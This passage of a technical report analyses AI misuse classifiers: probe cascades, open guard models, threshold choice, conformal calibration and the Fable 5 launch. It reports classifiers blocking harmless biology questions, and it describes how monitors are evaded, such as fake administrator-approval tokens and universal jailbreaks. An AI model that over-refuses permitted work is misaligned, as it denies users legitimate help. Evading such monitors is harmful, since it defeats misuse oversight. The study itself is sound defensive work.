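| Opening | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Opening | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.119 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| End | 3 | 0.879 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
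| Loss with equal weights | | | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| Loss with the formula's weights | | | 0.09 | 2.84 |

If the exchange is harmful, these scores are good because they are low at the start and high once the harm appears. Equal weights would still give a large loss, with 96% of it coming from the opening, where the probe was right to score low. The formula reduces the loss to almost nothing. If the exchange is harmless, the high scores at the end are a false alarm, and the formula penalises them more than twice as heavily as equal weights would. The probe also can't get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless. If all four positions of a harmful exchange scored −4, they would have equal weights and the loss would be 4.02.

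Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and it did best when it combined them and when it used every layer of the model. The team tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of training, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

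The probe and the Haiku classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than those of two separate language models, and averaging their scores caught more attacks than using either alone. The team chose the averaging weights on the same data they used to report the result, which somewhat inflates it, although nearly equal weights worked about as well as the best ones.

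### The final system

In the system Cunningham and colleagues settled on, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. The classifier's score outweighs the probe's indication of a problem, though a much higher probe score would have reversed the result.

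Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flags were correct, so the share of exchanges flagged wrongly could be anything up to 0.05%.

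The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the older pair of classifiers. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming findings occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson model).

| System | Model it guarded | Cost | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010 to 0.032) | 0.073% |
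| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001 to 0.032) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

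Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for the older generation of classifiers: 0.38% in their text, cited from Sharma and colleagues, and 0.073% in their table. These figures describe different classifiers. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations from a classifier that used a constitution about chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the refusal rate in the first week on live traffic for a new version of the old design, which Cunningham and colleagues built themselves. This version covered all four kinds of weapon, and they set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

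The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from a baseline of 0.073%, the drop is 32%. The final system also refused about a third more traffic than either of the two intermediate systems, which may be a reasonable trade-off given that it uses an eighth as much compute as the cascade.

### How far the red-teaming goes

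Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made one high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call the system the most robust they evaluated, and its rate of high-risk findings is the lowest in the table. But a rate based on one finding is very uncertain. The interval for the final system, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, overlaps much of the interval for the oldest system, 0.010 to 0.032.

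Comparing the counts directly can reveal a difference that overlapping intervals hide. Red-teamers made 14 findings against the oldest and newest systems together, and the newest received 22% of the attempts. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the newest would have one or none of the 14 findings about 15% of the time. The result therefore suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies, because a red-teamer may send thousands of prompts while developing a single attack, and those prompts aren't independent trials.

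The campaigns also differed. The systems guarded three different models, and a more capable model may be easier or harder to exploit. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better information and a higher reward should help attackers, which counts in the final system's favour, but the effect of the new questions is unknown.

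A bounty programme can miss attacks that experts find, as the cascade of two exchange classifiers shows. In the programme, the cascade had a slightly lower rate of findings than the exchange classifier, and no single attack got answers to every question at the level of detail an unguarded model gives. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable expert result for the final system. The final system's record in the bounty programme is good evidence that it resists attackers of the kind who took part, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a well-equipped group with months to spend.

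### Probes on very long prompts

Google has also put probes into its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection gets harder as prompts get longer. The probes run only on the prompt. The team trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, where a harmful request might be a few lines among entire software projects.

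The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because a few dozen suspicious tokens hardly change the average over a million. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms, because a long harmless text has many more tokens that could score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times as much compute.

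Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in that it has two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second check, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap widely.

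Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers because an attacker can control a model's output more easily than its internal state. In Google's tests, however, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised automatically, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The two companies tested different kinds of misuse, and cyberattacks are an especially hard case because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work.

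A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads, and a new version of the model may represent the same idea with a different pattern of numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes from four families of base models on later models trained from them. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, even though the relevant direction in the activations had turned by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one set of prompts did not carry over to another, and on an independent set the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

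### Open guard models

An operator that rents a model usually can't access its activations, so it can't add a probe. It can instead run a separate guard model, and several companies publish ones that anyone can download. These models differ mainly in where the policy is stored and when they output a classification.

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) set the pattern for guards with fixed categories. Its designers write a taxonomy (a list of risks) and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text for each risk, then fine-tune a language model to apply them. Llama Guard 3, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 8 billion parameters and covers 13 categories, including defamation, elections, privacy and violent crimes. It reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's tests. A guard like this suits an operator whose rules match the list. A bank's rule against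 discussing competitors isn't on it. Meta reported that the original model adapted well to other guidelines, but the bank would have to test that for its own rule.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges text against a written policy supplied by the operator rather than a fixed list. The model reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which have to infer the rules from labelled examples. To change the policy, an operator only has to edit the document, instead of labelling new examples and retraining a classifier. Operators can also share policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, written as prompts for this model.

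A model that reads a policy may still apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gives each model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right, the smaller 43.6%, and GPT-5 43.2%. This measure is strict enough that if there were five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently, it would score 47%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

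OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content its internal version examines. Operators can read the model's written reasoning to look for where a judgement went wrong, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

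Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, also from October 2025, returns to fixed categories but adds a middle verdict, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others forbid. An operator can treat these cases as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict it wants to be. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team assigned this label without having people mark each case. They trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was strict and the other permissive. Where the two disagreed about an example, the team labelled it controversial.

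One version of Qwen3Guard judges complete text, and another, called Stream, gives a verdict after every token. Stream has two small classifiers on its final layer, one for the prompt and one for the reply. Unsafe replies can have harmless openings, a problem that Anthropic handled in the loss and Qwen3Guard handles in the training labels. The developers cut each unsafe reply off at every token and had several models continue it many times. If at least 85% of the continuations from a token were unsafe or controversial, a judge model (a language model used to grade text) then assessed the unfinished text without the continuations. The first token to fail both tests marks the start of the unsafe part, and everything before it is labelled safe. The judge is necessary because some models will continue almost any text in a harmful way, so the first test alone could label harmless text as unsafe.

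This trains Stream directly on where the harm begins, while Anthropic's probe has to learn it from labels for whole exchanges. The method requires generating a lot of extra text during training, and any errors by the judge pass into the labels. Checking every token also creates more chances for a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares guards of this type, counts a reply as flagged if the guard triggers at any token. A guard that wrongly triggers on one token in 10,000, independently each time, would flag about 5% of harmless 500-token replies.

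### Guards that reason without writing

Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which tends to make them more accurate but much slower. GuardReasoner, for example, writes about 270 tokens for each decision. Several research groups in 2026 tried to keep the accuracy and avoid the delay through latent reasoning. In this method, the model feeds its internal state straight into the next step instead of choosing a word and reading it back. A few such steps replace the written reasoning.

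The training begins with written reasoning and gradually takes it away. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, replaced the text stage by stage with internal states in a guard called CoLaGuard. It matched GuardReasoner's accuracy, ran 12.9 times faster and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, let their guard stop as soon as it estimates that further steps are unnecessary, and the largest version averaged fewer than two steps. They also timed several guards under the same conditions, in batches of eight inputs:

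| Guard (8 billion parameters) | How it reaches a verdict | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Gives the label directly | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, complete-text version | Gives the label directly | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner | Writes its reasoning first | 792 ms |
| CoLaGuard | Latent reasoning | 59 ms |
| RealGuard | Latent reasoning | 57 ms |

RealGuard's smaller versions took 27 and 49 ms. Latent reasoning removes nearly all the delay of written reasoning, but it is no faster than giving a label directly, so any advantage over a direct guard has to come from accuracy. RealGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard was less than half a point out of 100 on a score that combines missed violations and false alarms.

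*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which reasons without writing out any steps. It appends 32 learned tokens to the prompt: eight for a harmless interpretation, eight for a harmful one and sixteen for comparing the two. The model processes them all in a single pass. Handling one input at a time, LR-Guard takes 70 ms to give only a verdict, or 505 ms if it also lists the phrases that make the prompt unsafe. The guard it learned from, which writes out its reasoning in full, takes almost ten seconds.

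Latencies from different papers are a poor basis for choosing between guards. Islam and colleagues cite a latency of 342 ms for CoLaGuard, taken from its developers' paper. That is nearly six times what Liu and colleagues measured. Latency depends on hardware, batch size and output length, so operators have to time guards on their own machines and traffic.

Latent reasoning also leaves nothing for a person to read when a user disputes a flag, but RealGuard and LR-Guard can both produce an explanation on request. RealGuard does this with a separate small model, which adds about a quarter of a second, and a judge model rated up to 88% of its explanations acceptable. An acceptable explanation may still not describe what produced the verdict. To test whether the hidden states affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced those of one example with those of another. States from an example with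 the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct answer, so the states influence the verdict. The experiment doesn't establish that the explanations describe that influence accurately.

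## False alarms, missed violations and the choice of threshold

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million exchanges, and 100 of them violate its policy. Its classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.05% of everything else. It finds 95 violations and misses 5, but it also wrongly flags about 5,000 of the other 9,999,900 exchanges. These are false positives, or false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,095 flags are correct.

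Catching more violations would hardly change this, since a classifier that found all 100 would still be wrong in 98% of its flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one allowed exchange in 2,000 to about one in 105,000.

A second check helps because violations are much more common among the flagged exchanges (about one in 54) than in the original traffic (one in 100,000). If the second check also catches 95% of violations and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about 90 correct flags and 50 wrong ones remain. This estimate is optimistic, because harmless exchanges that the first classifier flagged are probably hard for the second check to tell from violations too.

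### Rates that reports mix up

Reports often use "false positive rate" for several different quantities. They differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ allowed exchanges | 0.05% |
| Flag rate | All flags ÷ all exchanges | 0.051% |
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 1.9% |
| False negative rate | Missed violations ÷ all violations | 5% |

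When violations are rare, the false positive rate and the flag rate are nearly equal, so a company can estimate the false positive rate from live traffic without reading any of it. But the flag rate doesn't measure precision or missed violations, because a classifier that flagged 5,095 exchanges at random would have the same flag rate and would probably catch no violations.

Precision depends on the share of violations in the traffic as well as on the classifier. On a test set with 45% violations, more than 99.9% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct.

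### The trade-off curve

A threshold determines how many violations a classifier misses and how many false alarms it raises. The table shows an invented classifier whose scores fall into four bands.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of allowed exchanges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| High | 25% | 0.9% | 28 |
| Medium | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

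If the operator flags only the top band, the classifier misses 40% of violations and flags 0.1% of allowed exchanges. Adding the second band cuts the misses to 15% but raises the false positive rate to 1%. Adding the third cuts the misses to 5% but raises the false positive rate to 10%. Plotting these pairs gives the trade-off curve, which statisticians call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

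The last column is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a score is among violations than among allowed exchanges. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule flags the highest ratios first. An operator who flagged the very high and medium bands but skipped the high one would catch 70% of violations with a false positive rate of 9.1%, whereas flagging the top two bands catches 85% at 1%. Whenever a rule skips a higher ratio in favour of a lower one, the operator can flag some of the higher-ratio exchanges in place of lower-ratio ones, catching just as many violations with fewer false alarms. To get error rates between those of two thresholds, the operator can flag a random part of a band. For example, flagging all of the very high band and half of the high band misses 27.5% of violations and wrongly flags 0.55% of allowed exchanges.

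*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this result to guardrails that decide whether an AI agent's next action may go ahead. No rule, wrapper or combination of classifiers that uses the same information can do better than the curve. If that information is only the classifier's score, no further processing of the score will help. If it is the full text of the exchange, a better classifier may still improve on the present one, since no real classifier extracts everything the text contains.

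A guard can achieve a better trade-off between false alarms and missed violations by using different information. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) studied models that take both images and text. Guards that read only the input often block requests that the model would have declined or answered with a warning. Their guard, OutGuard, uses the model's internal states to predict whether the output will be harmful. They report that it detects harmful content about as well as existing guards and blocks far fewer requests unnecessarily. Part of the gain comes from a change in what counts as an error. When the guard's task is to predict harmful outputs, blocking a harmful request that the model would have refused counts as a false alarm.

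Papers often summarise the whole curve as the area under it, which is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random allowed exchange. The area can hide differences at low false positive rates, the only part of the curve that a service with rare violations can use. Ray found three judge models with areas of about 0.81 whose curves differed visibly at these rates.

The result also assumes that a flag doesn't affect what happens next. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a guard while an attacker tried to hijack the agent. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the guard, but in 5 it succeeded only with the guard, because blocking one action had changed what the agent did next. Similarly, chat users can reword a blocked prompt.

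### The cost of each mistake

The curve shows which combinations of errors are possible. Choosing between them requires a view of how bad each error is.

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange with a given score violates the policy, *M* the cost of missing a violation and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The operator should therefore flag it when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

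p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a violation. Low precision can therefore be reasonable. In the opening example, the flags are worth having on average if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Ray derives the same rule for agents, with an extra term for how blocking an action affects later ones.

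The probability *p* depends on the prevalence π, the share of all exchanges that violate the policy. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an exchange is a violation equal its likelihood ratio times the odds before anyone looked at the score. The rule then becomes:

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − π) / π

If one exchange in 100,000 is a violation and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 100 to justify a flag. With the invented classifier, the operator should therefore flag only the top band. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off drops to 10 and the operator should flag the second band too.

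A classifier's raw score usually can't be used as *p*. A score of 0.7 may correspond to a probability far below 70% on live traffic, especially if violations were common in the training data.

Whether a false alarm or a miss should count for more is a judgement that depends on the use. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) built a prompt filter for Chinese legal and compliance questions, many of which mention crimes for innocent reasons. A fast classifier handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a slower model. Chen chose the threshold for passing a question on by penalising false alarms more than misses and limiting the average delay. A developer worried about biological weapons would give misses more weight. A false alarm also does less harm if a weaker model answers the question than if the user gets no answer.

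### Conformal calibration

An operator that doesn't want to quantify how bad each kind of error is can instead set the share of violations it is willing to miss and choose a threshold to match. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that holds for any classifier, even a poor one.

The operator collects *n* known violations, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated miss rate δ, the operator rounds (*n* + 1)δ down to a whole number *k*. The *k*th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the classifier flags everything at or above it. With 99 violations and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

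Suppose a new violation arrives from the same source as the other 99. It is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The classifier misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

The argument depends on the new violation being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order of arrival gives no information about their scores. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations. The guarantee also sets no limit on false alarms.

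The method must therefore flag every exchange when (*n* + 1)δ is less than 1, because *k* is then 0 and no other threshold keeps the guarantee. Avoiding this requires at least 19 known violations for a 5% tolerance and 999 for a 0.1% tolerance. An agent requires more, because each action is another chance to fail. Under Ray's simplest method, a 10% tolerance spread over 20 actions leaves 0.5% for each, which requires at least 199 known violations.

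Ray tested 23 judge models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, using 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant. Only half of the 35 goals were available for calibration at a time, so with a 5% tolerance every judge blocked everything. With a 10% tolerance, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

Poor classifiers block too much even when there are enough examples. On a separate set of 60 agent actions, Ray calibrated four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to miss at most 10% of violations. The smallest, whose scores were close to random, blocked every allowed action. The next size up blocked 58%, and the two largest blocked 3% and 4%. All four met the target on average, so a certified miss rate is of little use without the false positive rate.

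Attackers break the exchangeability assumption because they choose violations that the classifier will score low. Ray appended 16 tokens claiming an administrator's approval to each of the 35 attackers' goals. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The effect on the other three was unclear.

An operator can allow for attacks by calibrating to a stricter target. If no attack can raise the miss rate by more than 4 points at any threshold, calibrating to 6% keeps it within 10%, but causes more false alarms. Increases as large as those Ray measured would reach the 10% limit on their own. The operator also has to prove that the limit on the increase holds for every possible attack, because testing particular phrases only shows that the largest possible increase is at least as large as the largest one found.

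### The safety margin

When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to block some requests that are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin and explains that it makes the classifier more likely to catch every harmful request. The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, since a prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks something that is probably harmless.

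Anthropic reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same and classed the technique as a minor jailbreak. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worth it.

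The margin was much wider in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead. According to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on tests by The Verge, Fable 5 wouldn't describe a cell membrane or explain what causes hay fever. Explaining hay fever doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so these blocks clearly fall within the margin.

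Dual-use research is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic places such work outside the margin, among the content it means to block, because the same knowledge could help an attacker. A better classifier would help the hay fever sufferer who is wrongly blocked, but the vaccine researcher needs a different policy or a way to show Anthropic who is asking.

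A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 soon after its launch. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall figure depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The results by subject are more informative:

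| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics (15 each) | 0 |

School biology questions were flagged more often than virology questions, which is odd. With so few questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the gap is real, a low threshold can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that ranked the risks well would flag virology first. The result for computer security doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of blocked coding requests, because exam questions test knowledge and don't involve working on code.

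In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have caused more missed violations, which a better classifier can avoid. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. It gives no miss rate for either version, so the 85% reduction alone doesn't show how much the classifier improved.

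### Error rates on published tests

The most recent broad comparison of guard models is *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 guards on the prompts, written reasoning and replies from 5,000 exchanges. About 45% of the exchanges had unsafe replies. Three language models labelled the examples by majority vote, and people labelled the ones where the models couldn't point to supporting text.

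Most errors by Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 were false alarms, while most errors by the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard were missed violations. On a combined score for replies, Llama Guard 2 got 63 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 got 66. Guards with similar overall scores can therefore suit very different operators.

The table gives the best-balanced results from Wu and colleagues alongside figures from Chen and Ray.

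| Guard | Test | Violations missed | Allowed items flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | TRACE prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | TRACE replies | 10.6% | 14.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| Laya, before tuning | Chinese legal questions | 15.4% | 35.7% | Chen |
| Laya, after tuning | Chinese legal questions | 1.6% | 0.4% | Chen |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 60 agent actions | 15% | 9% | Ray |
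| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | AgentDojo tasks | 46% | 10% | Ray |

None of these results predicts precision in live use. On TRACE replies, 83% of YuFeng-XGuard's flags were correct. With the same error rates on the 10 million exchanges of the opening example, it would catch 89 violations and raise nearly 1.5 million false alarms, so about 0.006% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because some of TRACE's safe replies answer harmful prompts and are harder to judge than ordinary conversation. Still, an operator couldn't use automatic blocking with a false positive rate anywhere near 15%.

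Chen's 35.7% false-alarm rate comes from a small model, Laya, before any training on the task. It flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions, such as whether a particular act would be a crime under a named article of the law. Chen suggests that the model reacted more to alarming words than to the questions containing them. After training on similar examples, it flagged one of the 238.

### Why a threshold fails on new traffic

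Llama Guard's false positive rate was almost the same on both of Ray's tests, but the share of violations it missed tripled. Meta trained the guard to recognise harmful content, and an attacker's instruction to an agent may contain none. An operator that watched only the flag rate would not have noticed that the threshold was failing.

Harmless traffic can also change, and a false positive rate measured on one kind of traffic doesn't describe how a classifier performs on another. The probes whose thresholds failed on an independent set of prompts had the same problem. Chen's tuned model wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless legal questions but 27% of the harmless items in SafetyBench-ZH, a set of general safety questions in Chinese. The second figure was 24.7% before tuning, so training on legal questions had not reduced it and may have raised it slightly. Overall accuracy on the general questions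 also fell, from 60.3% to 56.8%. Adding 458 general examples to the training data lowered the false positive rate on those questions to 19.8% and left it at 0.4% on the legal ones.

A change in prevalence can make the old threshold wrong even if neither error rate changes. If violations rise from one in 100,000 exchanges to one in 1,000, perhaps because a new jailbreak is circulating, the precision of the classifier in the opening example rises from under 2% to about 66%. If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a flag falls from 100 to about 1, so the operator should now flag many exchanges that it was right to let through before.

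Because almost all of their traffic is harmless, operators can fairly easily run the classifier on a sample and move the threshold until the flag rate is acceptable. Anthropic's team did much the same with a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Misses are much harder to correct for. At one violation in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen exchanges to find the 19 violations that conformal calibration needs for a 5% tolerance. Violations written by red-teamers or other models are easier to collect, but they may not resemble real ones. Reviewers can also find real violations among the exchanges the classifier flagged, but these all scored above the old threshold, so a miss rate calculated from them will be too low.

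## What happens after a flag: blocking, fallback and hidden changes

When a classifier flags an exchange, the operator has to choose what the system does next. That choice affects how much a wrong flag harms the user and whether the user learns of it.

| Response | What the user receives | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An error, a fixed message or a reply that breaks off | That the system stopped the exchange, and sometimes which rule applied |
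| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | Which model answered, if the product shows it |
| Rewrite | The reply with some of it masked or replaced | That something is missing, if the change leaves a mark |
| Hidden weakening | A deliberately worse answer from the same model | Nothing |
| Later review | The ordinary answer | Nothing at first, though a warning or ban may follow |

When a request is blocked, an honest user can reword the question or look elsewhere, but an attacker sees the same message and learns that the attempt failed. In an internal test at Anthropic, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task. It could rewind or start again after each block because the blocks were visible. Secretly weakening the answer removes that signal, but an honest user may then rely on a bad answer. Later review also gives the attacker no signal, and the user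 still gets the model's real answer.

Falling back to a weaker model makes a wrong flag less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. But the user also gets an answer when the flag is right, so fallback is safe only if the weaker model's answer can't do much harm.

Anthropic tried most of these responses on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and changed several of them under public and government pressure.

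### The launch of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

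Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but a session may contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges, a 5% rate could mean that anywhere from 0.25% of exchanges (one in each affected session) to 5% (all of them) fell back. The figure is therefore hard to compare with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's earlier system flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The average also hides large differences between users. Fable fell back on most biology and chemistry requests, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop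 disease, and two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Six teams are too few to establish much, but the result helps explain Anthropic's caution.

The effect of a flag also depended on the product. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the request went to Opus automatically. In the Messages API, which developers use to build their own products, the system blocked the request by default and returned a reason with a category. Developers could write their own fallback or opt in to Anthropic's. A wrong flag therefore gave an app user a somewhat worse answer, but a developer's customer could get no answer at all if the developer hadn't set up a fallback.

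Most of the launch tests concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic ran a set of hacking tasks with Fable set to block instead of falling back, and the model made no progress. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in that test. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

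The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. This is better evidence of how well Fable resists skilled attackers than the clean results, which came from the public techniques and single requests a casual attacker would try. Experts had also found universal jailbreaks that a bounty programme had missed in one of Anthropic's earlier classifier systems. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and says it aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

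Even when a flag is right, fallback still gives the user access to Opus 4.8, whose abilities in dual-use cybersecurity CyberScoop called impressive but not unique. Someone planning an attack gains little from this, since Opus was already available. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the arrangement on similar grounds. He argues that the alternative to Fable was using Opus for every request, rather than Mythos, and that returning to Opus for only 5% of requests is better.

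That argument works for someone who asks about many subjects, but it hardly applies to a biologist, because Opus answered nearly all of a biologist's questions to Fable. It also assumes that a flagged user gets an answer at least as good as Opus would give, which one of Fable's safeguards did not guarantee.

### The hidden safeguard

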